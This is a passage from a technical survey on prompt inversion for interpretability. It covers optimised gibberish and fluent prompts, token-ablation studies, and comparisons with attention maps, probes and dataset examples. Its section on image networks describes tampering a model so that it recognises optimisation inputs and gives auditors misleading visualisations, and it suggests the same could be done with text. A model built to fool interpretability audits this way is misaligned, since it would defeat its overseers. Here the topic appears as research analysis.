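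The question about *Friends* resembles the generic phrase in the corpus example. Almost any "when did" question makes every date somewhat more likely, and a common type of question has a high prior, so such a prompt can have a good posterior score without singling out the target. Matching the model's confidence on human questions is also an easy standard to meet, since a model this small probably gets many of those questions wrong too.

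### Hotter chains

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, used a Chinese poem to show how a sampler can get stuck. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model the poem's title and last line, and ran the sampler to find the line between them. The correct answer was the third line, but the sampler started from the first line, which the model had generated. A single chain never found anything better than the first line.

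They then ran nine chains at different temperatures. A chain at temperature T samples from the posterior raised to the power 1/T, so a higher temperature makes poor prompts easier to accept. At T = 2, the chance of moving from the common phrase to the rare one rises from 4.5% to about 21%. The hotter chains explore widely and can swap prompts with the cooler ones. The chain at T = 1 recovered the correct line.

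This is one hand-picked example, and the method takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Ou also tested it on 24 small tasks, where the prompt had to work as an instruction for new inputs. Average accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, but on one task it fell from 81% to 49% even though the posterior score had improved greatly. The sampler had only six examples of each task, and the instruction it found for that one fit them too closely.

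### ContextBench: measuring the trade-off

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on how strongly their prompts produce a chosen effect and how natural the text is. In one set of tasks, which resembles next-token inversion, the method may rewrite one sentence of a short story to make the model continue with a target word instead of the expected one. In a story about a hiker who reaches a summit, the model has to predict "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO's solution was "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

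The score is the target's logit minus that of the expected word. Graham and colleagues counted only sentences with a log-perplexity between 3 and 9, with the lower limit set because very low values often indicate repetition. None of GCG's story sentences fell within this range. The upper limit, a perplexity of about 8,100, is generous. EPO's "dog" prompt, which contains fragments of code, would have passed with a perplexity of 6,718.

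Within the range, EPO beat sentences written by people on 76.6% of stories, but GPT-4o, given only the story and the target word, beat EPO on 87.5%. When the target is an ordinary word in an ordinary story, a capable language model can do better than the search without access to the gradients EPO uses.

The result was very different for 102 features inside Gemma 2 2B. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of the features for which both had a qualifying prompt, even though GPT-4o was given a description of each feature and examples that activated it. This suggests that gradients are most useful when it is hard to guess what the target responds to.

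Graham and colleagues also developed two ways to make EPO's prompts more fluent. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 steps and asks for more natural variations, without revealing the target word. It beat plain EPO on 68.8% of stories. EPO-Inpainting, which they used only for the features, keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has another model rewrite most of the rest. Both methods can change several tokens at once, which helps with words split into multiple tokens, where single-token swaps get stuck.

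Fluency did not prevent shortcuts. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word in eight, while EPO-Assist did so in two. Banning the target word would prevent this, but other shortcuts are harder to classify. In a story about a healthcare plan, the target was "rash" in the sense of reckless. EPO produced text about shingles, fever and headache, which made the medical sense likely. This is a failure if the aim is a coherent story, but it correctly identifies one context in which the model assigns a high probability to "rash".

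Graham and colleagues tested log-perplexity as a measure of fluency by having five people rate 80 of the sentences. The ratings agreed closely with it (absolute rank correlation 0.94). But the sentences ranged from completely unnatural to perfectly fluent, so agreement may be weaker among sentences that are all readable. Generic wording and repetition also lower perplexity, and its value depends on the model used to compute it.

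### What the prior costs the interpreter

A readable prompt is easier to interpret, but some of its words may be there only because they make the text more natural. *Feature Visualization* describes the same problem with images, where strong priors produce the most realistic pictures but may make it unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the prior.

For example, one of BayesPrompt's questions for "Sebastian Vettel" is "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". The model that supplied the prior had been trained on factual questions, so "who" and the question form are not good evidence of a link to Vettel. "Driver" is better evidence, because it also appeared in a prompt that plain GCG found by starting from random tokens, without a prior.

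If the prior comes from the frozen model, the fluent parts of a prompt at least reflect what that model learned about text in general. A separate model that scores fluency, rewrites prompts or supplies the starting prompt adds its own patterns. For example, GPT-4o's phrasing in an EPO-Assist prompt provides little information about Gemma.

A researcher can partly separate the two influences by changing one word at a time and measuring the effect on the target alone. In EPO's prompts for "dog", replacing the final "a" with "your" raised the margin by 2.55, but then changing "startle" to "rile" raised it by only 0.16. Using "your" instead of "a" therefore matters much more in this prompt than the choice between those two verbs.

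Comparing prompts at different penalty weights also helps identify words linked to the target. "Canine" opens every reported "dog" prompt from a perplexity of 208 up to 18,840, so it does not depend on a strong fluency penalty. However, the prompts in a single EPO run all descend from the same prompt after each restart, so they may share a word simply because they inherited it. A word that appears in separate runs from different random starts is better evidence of a link to the target.

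## What optimised prompts contain and how models process them

A search that maximises only the target's likelihood usually returns gibberish, but models respond to that gibberish in consistent ways. Several groups have studied which tokens in these prompts matter and how models process them. Most of their targets are whole sentences or documents, which constrain a prompt much more than a single next token does.

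### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for gibberish with the same effect as a given natural prompt. They had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, generate 100 documents from a natural prompt p\*. They then used GCG to look for the prompt p that made those documents most probable:

p = argmax Σ_i log P(d_i | p)

This is the usual inversion objective, with 100 long targets d_i in place of one token. Solving it also minimises an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

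d_KL(p\* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)] over documents d generated from p\*

The first term does not depend on p, so the search can ignore it. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every document the same probability.

For "Describe the star formation process", the search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. Melamed and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the documents, and its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. If the logarithms are natural, the real prompt makes its own documents, on a geometric average, about 80 times as probable as the gibberish does and about 12 million times as probable as GPT-4's question does. A sensible paraphrase can be a much worse match than a garbled string, although only the search had access to Vicuna's probabilities.

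Across 100 instructions, the optimised prompt beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when GCG started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Some of the meaningful words in the optimised prompts may therefore be left over from the starting text, but not all of them can be. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", while the optimised prompt was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". This prompt contains "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two", but GPT-4's question contains neither "two" nor "ways".

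### Transfer to other models

A prompt that works only because of a quirk in Vicuna's weights should fail on other models. To test this, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's optimised prompts to other models and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original natural prompt.

| Model | Responses with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B (source of the prompts) | 71% |
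| Llama2-7b-chat | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% |

Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, the model used in the search, which is hard to explain by a quirk of Vicuna. But these searches all started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and the rating only measures whether a response answers the question. A capable chat model could answer it from "aerate soil" and "ways" alone. It would help to know how the same models respond to only the recognisable words.

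Melamed and colleagues ran a stricter test on the Pythia models, which share a design and training data but differ in size. They started GCG from arbitrary tokens and measured the divergence itself. Prompts optimised on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. Smaller models may respond to accidental patterns that don't affect larger ones, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

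### Removing and replacing tokens

In the optimised prompts that Melamed and colleagues studied, the strange tokens affect the output even though they look like padding around a few meaningful words. Replacing each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for unknown text generally changed the output more in these prompts than in natural ones.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results. They recorded how a model continued Wikipedia passages under greedy decoding, then used GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations, which averaged about nine tokens. For Pythia-1.4B, they found such prompts for 2,473 of about 5,000 passages, so their results cover only the continuations for which GCG succeeded.

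They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

| Model | Prompts with at least one removable token | Average number removed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 1.2 |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 0.4 |

The removable tokens are probably filler, since GCG has to fill all ten positions even when fewer would be enough. In Pythia-1.4B, digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 32.9% of the removed tokens and 24.5% of the rest.

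Even Pythia-12B still needed about seven of the ten tokens. Natural prompts were far more redundant. In Pythia-6.9B, the same procedure removed an average of 23.8 of their 39.0 tokens, often leaving telegraphic text. This may be why a placeholder does more damage to an optimised prompt, which has fewer redundant tokens. The redundancy of natural prompts also makes the compression less impressive, since a ten-token prompt replaces a passage that could itself be cut to about 15 tokens.

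The two studies also measure different things. KL divergence is affected by any shift in probability, while a greedy continuation changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. Removing a token from the prompt can therefore affect the KL divergence without changing the greedy continuation.

Rakotonirina and colleagues next replaced each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the training data. Most replacements changed the continuation drastically, but many positions had some substitutes that left it unchanged. Numbers were often interchangeable, as were common surnames such as "Smith" and "Brown".

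Replacing a token in the prompt sometimes changed the continuation in a way that made sense. One prompt containing "Phoenix" led Pythia-6.9B to write "making it the largest city in Arizona". When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona". Word meanings were compared automatically in cases where exactly one word of the continuation changed. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48%. The tendency is real but weak, and such one-word changes occurred in only about 3% of cases in Pythia-1.4B.

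How many tokens relate to the content depends on how strictly one counts. In Pythia-1.4B, excluding the last token, only 2.25% of the tokens that remained after deletion also occurred in the natural prompt, compared with 0.66% of the deleted ones. In a looser test, the four researchers labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant for the continuation. Among word-like tokens, the important ones had a median of 2 harmless substitutes and the unimportant ones 23, so the model tended to be more sensitive to the tokens that looked relevant to a reader. But the labellers could see the continuation, which makes it easy to find a connection in hindsight, and all four agreed on only 63% of a test sample.

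Word order also matters, but its effect varies by model. Melamed and colleagues shuffled both prompts in each pair. In the Pythia models, shuffling harmed the natural prompt more in practically every pair. In Vicuna, the two kinds of prompt were about equally sensitive, and in Mistral-7B shuffling harmed the natural prompt more in only 25% of pairs. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling an optimised prompt in Pythia-6.9B almost always led to a very different continuation. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the shuffled prompts averaged 0.03, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. This is evidence against their expectation that the earlier tokens would act as an unordered bag of keywords. However, shuffling also splits words that span several tokens, which may explain part of the effect.

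### The last token

The last token could rarely be removed and almost never be replaced, because the model computes its prediction at the last position, where that token's embedding enters directly. Earlier tokens can influence the prediction only through attention, which carries information from one position to another.

The last token is also the most natural part of an optimised prompt. In the prompts from Pythia-1.4B, most pairs of neighbouring tokens never occur in the model's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in ordinary text. For instance, one prompt mentions California, drones and airlines in no sensible order and ends with "license from", which the model continues with "the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)". The last token matched that of the natural prompt in 11.1% of cases.

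The fluent prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for single tokens follow the same pattern. Those for "AI" end in "an", and those for "grand" end in "its". The last position may matter even more when there is only one target token, because the prompt doesn't have to keep a longer continuation on topic. But a word like "an" also makes thousands of other words likely, so the earlier tokens still have to narrow the choice.

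### Punctuation, nouns and rare tokens

In *Demystifying optimized prompts*, a follow-up to the evil-twins work, Melamed and colleagues optimised prompts for 17 open models and a small model of their own. They trained the small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that its prompts would contain no word fragments. They classified the tokens in the optimised prompts by part of speech and scored each token by the KL divergence that resulted from deleting it.

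One token usually had far more influence than the rest. In the base models, which are not trained as chat assistants, that token was most often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the next most common. In one prompt for the story model, deleting the final full stop caused a divergence of 16.23, while deleting the next most influential token, "Bee", caused 2.75. The pattern was similar in the natural version, "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", with 14.80 for the full stop and 7.65 for "Tom". Punctuation therefore seems to matter mainly because it tends to come last. Without the full stop, the model has to continue the old sentence instead of starting a new one.

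Optimised prompts also use rarer tokens than natural ones. In natural text, a few tokens account for most occurrences. Normalised entropy measures how evenly a set of prompts uses its tokens, where 1 means all are equally common. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.93 for optimised prompts and 0.80 for natural ones, and for the story model it was 0.90 and 0.71.

Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained, like " SolidGoldMagikarp", and so give the search a stronger signal. A simpler possibility is that the search returns mostly rare tokens because it draws from the whole vocabulary, where most tokens are rare, with no preference for common words. Comparing optimised prompts with prompts of random tokens would help to separate these explanations.

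### Do the two kinds of prompt use the same units?

A language model can process two prompts differently and still produce the same output. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) looked for such differences in two of Meta's OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The prompts were templates written by people, five-token templates generated by AutoPrompt, or soft prompts of five vectors.

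The larger model answered correctly 29% of the time with the human templates, 46% with the AutoPrompt templates and 58% with the soft prompts. The AutoPrompt templates had a perplexity of about 30,300, compared with 400 for the human ones. Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units were active in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each position separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units ranged from 33 to 66 between two prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds.

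The human templates were close paraphrases of each other, so they would share units in any case. That doesn't explain why AutoPrompt templates from different random starts had more in common with each other than with the human ones. There is fairly good evidence that these two models process human and AutoPrompt templates by separate routes, although the overlap between the two kinds tended to be higher in the larger model.

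The role of the distinctive units is less certain. Kervadec and colleagues selected units that were often active for one kind of prompt and rarely for the others, then looked up which vocabulary items activated them most. The units for human prompts responded mainly to ordinary words. In the smaller model, the units for AutoPrompt responded to many coding terms, such as "iterator" and "expr", which Kervadec and colleagues took as a sign of "non-linguistic" processing. In the larger model, however, the AutoPrompt units responded to many more regular words. The sample was also very small, with only four units per model meeting the criteria for AutoPrompt, though looser criteria gave similar results.

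They also ran AutoPrompt on three copies of the larger model with random weights. The resulting prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. The effect therefore depends on something the model learned, even if only as a side effect.

*Demystifying optimized prompts* covers more models. For each layer, Melamed and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell optimised from natural prompts using the activations at the last token. The classifiers were highly accurate even when limited to a few activations. Since they used only the last position, they may partly have been recognising typical last tokens. Puzzlingly, similar classifiers did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones. Random tokens are at least as unlike ordinary text as optimised prompts are, so either the successful classifiers detected something other than general unnaturalness, or the comparison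 with random prompts was flawed.

Melamed and colleagues expected optimised prompts to depend more heavily on these distinctive activations than natural prompts do. When they set the activations to zero, the ten most probable next tokens clearly changed, but in most layers the change was about as large for natural prompts as for optimised ones. The activations are useful for telling the two kinds of prompt apart, but that is not evidence that they make optimised prompts work.

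In a last experiment, Melamed and colleagues compared how each pair of prompts was processed across the layers. They applied the model's output step to the last position after every layer, as if the network ended there, and measured the KL divergence between the two predictions. In chat models, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they were less similar from the start but also converged late. Some convergence was inevitable because the experiment included only pairs with similar outputs, but this selection did not require it to happen so late. The middle layers evidently handle the two prompts differently.

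### The warning from image networks

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that an image optimised for feature visualisation can be unrelated to how a network processes ordinary images. They added a small circuit to a trained image classifier, including a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimisation. The circuit passes on the original unit's response when the input is a photograph and a different unit's response when it is synthetic. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs can therefore produce a visualisation of a donut. Applying this method to the entire last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

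In another version, they used the fact that optimised images produce much higher activations than photographs do. They added units that stay inactive below a threshold no photograph reaches. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both constructions require tampering with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified one. They compared the activations for a class's visualisation with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

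They also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, knows those two values, and uses a rule to predict the unit's response to every other input. For any rule, there is a unit with the same extremes for which at least one prediction is off by at least half the unit's range, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint.

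The proof's main point applies directly to text. Two language models could share the same best prompt for "dog" and give "dog" the same probability after it, yet make completely different predictions after "I went for a walk with my". The proof concerns only what the best prompt guarantees and doesn't describe how trained models usually behave. A researcher who also measures the effect of changing individual words has more information than the proof assumes.

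The tampering argument is plausible for text but untested in these experiments. Tampering would require a detector for optimised prompts, and the classifiers in *Demystifying optimized prompts* suggest that one would be easy to build for gibberish. Fluent prompts should be harder to detect. The risk matters most to an auditor examining a model supplied by someone else, and much less to a researcher inverting an ordinary copy of GPT-2.

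The comparison of activations is the hardest part to transfer from image models to language models. The late convergence in language models resembles the result for images, but photographs of one class share visible features, while the texts that can precede "dog" may have almost nothing in common. Two natural prompts for the same next token might also produce very different activations. A fair test would first measure this variation among natural prompts, then check whether optimised prompts fall outside it.

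### Meaningful input or unusual pathways?

One interpretation is that optimised prompts are compressed but meaningful text. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used a GCG-like search to turn short passages into garbled strings from which two models could reconstruct the original. They then asked other models ordinary questions about the strings. Some passages described invented entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems. The baseline was the text the search started from, which was the passage's own words in random order with exclamation marks inserted.

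| Form of the passage | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

These are average accuracies for five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o. The strings convey more than the shuffled words. However, Duan and colleagues optimised them to preserve a passage's content, whereas prompt inversion optimises only for the effect on the target. The strings also keep many of the original words, and excluding those words from the search made the results much worse.

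The rival reading is that optimised prompts exploit unusual pathways that training left behind by accident. The low overlap between units and the divergence in the middle layers support this reading. Transfer between models doesn't rule it out because, as Kervadec and colleagues point out, models with similar designs and training data could share the same accidental pathways.

Even readable prompts can have effects that their meaning doesn't explain. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about tone, persona or ritual that never mentioned the task, then kept those that raised accuracy. On Qwen3.5-27B, the best of these averaged 73% across seven benchmarks, against 68% for a method that optimises relevant instructions. The prompts' effects were specific to particular models and tasks. Some of the gain may have simple causes,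 such as the length or format of the answers, but a reader would not have predicted it from the prompts.

The two readings are compatible, since a token can contribute its usual meaning while the network processes the whole string in an unusual way. For long targets, there is good evidence that meaning matters. "Két" (Hungarian for "two") and "ways" together mean "two ways", and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changes the continuation from Arizona to Canada. A model is also very unlikely to write the full name of the Federal Aviation Administration unless something in the prompt concerns aviation. The evidence is weaker for a single next token, which can become likely through the grammar of the prompt's last token or an accidental association.

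Relevant-looking words in an optimised prompt can be misleading evidence of what the model associates with the target. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran PEZ from random tokens with "Sebastian Vettel" as the target, one of the prompts contained "championships tyres gearbox Sebastian" but ended in "Václav Adams". The model's output was "Václav Adams", not the target.

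## How it differs from attention maps, probes, dataset examples and prompt recovery

An optimised prompt can show that an input makes a token likely, but not how the model arrived at the prediction or whether anyone would write such an input. Other methods address those questions. For example, a researcher might want to understand how a model comes to predict " dog", a token that includes the space before the word.

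| Method | What the researcher starts with | What the method computes | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | One input, such as "I went for a walk with my" | How heavily the model weights each position | At the last position, this part of the model draws mostly on "walk" |
| Probe | Many texts, labelled by whether they mention a pet | A classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations | The activations contain information about pets |
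| Dataset examples | A large collection of real text | The passages after which " dog" is most probable | These real contexts strongly predict " dog" |
| Prompt inversion | The target " dog" | An input that makes " dog" as probable as the search can manage | This input gives " dog" this probability |
| Prompt recovery | An output or internal state produced by a hidden input | A reconstruction of that input | Someone gave the model this text, or one like it |

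### Attention maps

Language models of the kind discussed here move information between positions through attention heads. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted average

Σ_t α_t h_t

where α_t is the weight on position t and h_t is the vector that the head reads from there. An attention map displays the weights.

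For "I went for a walk with my", an attention head might put 60% of its weight at the last position on "walk". That weight alone doesn't show that "walk" made " dog" likely. Pythia-12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each, so this one input produces 1,440 attention maps, and they may highlight different words. After the first layer, the vector at "walk" also contains information from earlier words, so a high weight there doesn't isolate the effect of "walk" itself.

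*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. Most of the experiments used BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the output, removing the words with the highest weights should change the output most, and changing the weights should also change the output.

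The first expectation was mostly wrong. The rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing it averaged about 0.3 on film reviews and was between 0.05 and 0.14 on posts about hockey and baseball. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the words in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

In the second test, they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Another set highlighted "was", yet the network still scored the review 0.01, or strongly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed that score by a median of only 0.006. Hospital records were a partial exception. When the network had identified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

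Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second set of attention weights that gives the same output doesn't make the first set meaningless. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced all the weights to be equal, the score on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

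They then trained complete networks to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new weights were equally informative, they gave them to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights but only 0.700 with the alternatives, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On anaemia records, however, both sets worked equally well.

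Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether an attention map explains a model's output depends on the kind of explanation wanted. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its output. Their results support using attention maps for plausible explanations but give little reason to treat a map as the only faithful explanation.

Neither study tested a model like Pythia, so the figures don't carry over directly. But Jain and Wallace suspected that attention agreed poorly with other measures of importance because the network mixed information between words before applying attention, and their results fit this. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradient-based measures of importance was about 0.65 in a simpler network without such mixing, compared with 0.37 in the BiLSTM. Models with dozens of layers mix information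 between words repeatedly, which should make the agreement worse.

A more direct test is to replace "walk" with "drive" and measure the change in the probability of " dog". Prompt inversion by token swaps is essentially a long series of such tests. Each one measures a real effect on the output but doesn't identify the attention heads that carried the information. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument also applies to optimised prompts. Finding another prompt that makes " dog" equally likely shows that the first isn't the only one that works, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the first works.

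### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. To study " dog", the researcher might collect thousands of passages, label each by whether it mentions a pet, and record the activations at the last position in a middle layer. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the activation vector and training sets A and b. If the probe correctly labels new passages, information about pets is available at that point in the network.

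High accuracy can also mean that the probe has learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition every time it appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

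| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units could memorise nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because the word at each position is easier to identify there.

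*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as quite unlike real language, because they give each word only one label and are best solved with a lookup table, whereas "love" in English can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probes. Low selectivity is a useful warning sign, but the exact number is hard to interpret.

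### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. For example, a model might represent whether a passage mentions a pet but still predict " dog" entirely from the phrase "a walk with my".

One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT predicted words from the altered activations. As a control,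 they removed the same number of random directions.

Removing broad part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT evidently used the part-of-speech information. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information slightly raised BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%.

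In that experiment, though, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, unlike in ordinary prediction. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about the beginnings of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when predicting a missing word. It may also use them in earlier layers, since this experiment altered only the last one.

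Prompt inversion avoids both problems with probes. It trains no classifier that could learn the task itself, and the researcher can verify the result by running the model on the optimised prompt and checking that, for example, " dog" has a probability of 0.9. However, the researcher does not control the input as they would with a probe, which describes activations on texts they chose. An inversion search may end on a string unlike any of those texts.

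Inversion also doesn't identify an internal mechanism. A prompt that contains "canine" could raise the probability of " dog" through information about animals or through an accidental association. To help distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could combine the methods by removing the directions linked to pets while running the model on the optimised prompt, then checking whether " dog" becomes less likely. The researcher would again need to remove random directions as a control.

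### Dataset examples

Researchers find dataset examples by running a model on a large collection of text and keeping the passages that produce the strongest response. The response is often the activation of a neuron or another unit, but it can also be the probability that the next token is " dog". Passages that already contain the word would probably dominate the list, so researchers would need to exclude them, just as they ban the target from the prompt in an inversion search.

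Thompson and colleagues compared dataset examples with EPO, their search for fluent prompts, on the neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". They scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 passages with the highest activations. EPO's prompts reached higher activations. Even at a log-perplexity of about 4, which is typical of Pile passages of the same length, their activations were 1 to 1.5 units above those from the dataset.

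The search also found unusual triggers for the neuron, including misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample" and the Spanish word "ejemplo". Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it more than either phrase did alone, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Such combinations are rare in real text, so even a large scan could easily miss them.

Prompts that activate a neuron more strongly don't always make it easier to understand. EPO found prompts that activated another neuron, in layer 3, more strongly than the dataset maximum of 4.6, but these prompts mixed words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron did.

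In a broader comparison, they chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for inputs that moved the model's activations as far as possible along each one. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens when its prompts could be arbitrarily strange, but the dataset did slightly better when they counted only prompts with a log-perplexity below 6. They did not apply this limit to the dataset passages, which may have helped the dataset a little. Random directions may not correspond to anything meaningful, so the result doesn't contradict the one for the "example" neuron. EPO's advantage among fluent prompts seems to depend on the target.

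These experiments used targets inside the model, so they don't show which method would find better contexts for " dog". Dataset examples have one clear advantage for this task because they can be much longer than EPO's 12-token prompts. For example, a story may make " dog" likely through details several paragraphs earlier.

Dataset examples can also show a neuron's typical behaviour, because a researcher can look at passages that activate it moderately as well as those that activate it most, and see how common each kind is. EPO searches for extremes, so someone who saw only its strongest prompts for the "example" neuron would miss the many other kinds of text that activate it moderately.

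EPO is more efficient than a dataset scan for studying a few neurons, but less efficient for surveying thousands. Sixty EPO runs on one neuron test about 4.6 million prompts, or 55 million tokens, roughly a ninth of the 500 million in the scan. But one scan can record every neuron at once, while EPO needs new runs for each neuron.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse-autoencoder features are often easier to interpret than neurons, so they are attractive targets for prompt searches. In 2024, researchers applied EPO to such features in GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The prompts mostly matched the topics of the dataset examples, and some of the GPT-2 prompts produced higher activations than any passage in the dataset. That dataset had only about three million tokens, so its highest activations were much easier to exceed than those in the 500 million tokens that Thompson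 and colleagues scanned.

Some results changed the researchers' interpretation. Dataset examples had suggested that one Gemma feature responded to prohibitions, but EPO's prompts were mostly about meetings. The original label may have been wrong, or the search may have found only one of several things that activate the feature. A next step would be to compare the feature's activations on new sentences about prohibitions and about meetings.

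Cardoso and colleagues describe the 2024 prompts as moderately interpretable. They give several reasons to search for prompts instead of relying on a dataset. A dataset is usually smaller than the model's training data, so it may contain few examples of a rare pattern. Patterns that occur together in it can also be hard to tell apart. If all the French passages in a dataset are about cooking, the examples won't show whether a feature responds to French or to food. A search can test combinations the dataset lacks and can optimize for more complicated goals, such as activating two features at once.

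They also argue that a search provides causal evidence, because the prompt it builds causes the activation. That is true of the whole prompt, but a dataset passage also causes the activation it produces. With either method, finding out which words are responsible requires changing them and running the model again.

Searches can also find unintended patterns. For example, EPO used symptoms of illness to make "rash" likely in a story about politics. Graham and colleagues point out that such shortcuts can be informative. A shortcut can show that a feature thought to represent a concept responds strongly to a particular spelling.

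### Recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities

Prompt recovery has to find the text someone gave the model, so an answer that makes " dog" just as likely can still be wrong.

The probabilities of all the other tokens contain much more information about the hidden text than the probability of " dog" alone. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Language Model Inversion* by replacing one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym. When the word was far from the end of the passage, the most likely next tokens hardly changed, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still shifted slightly.

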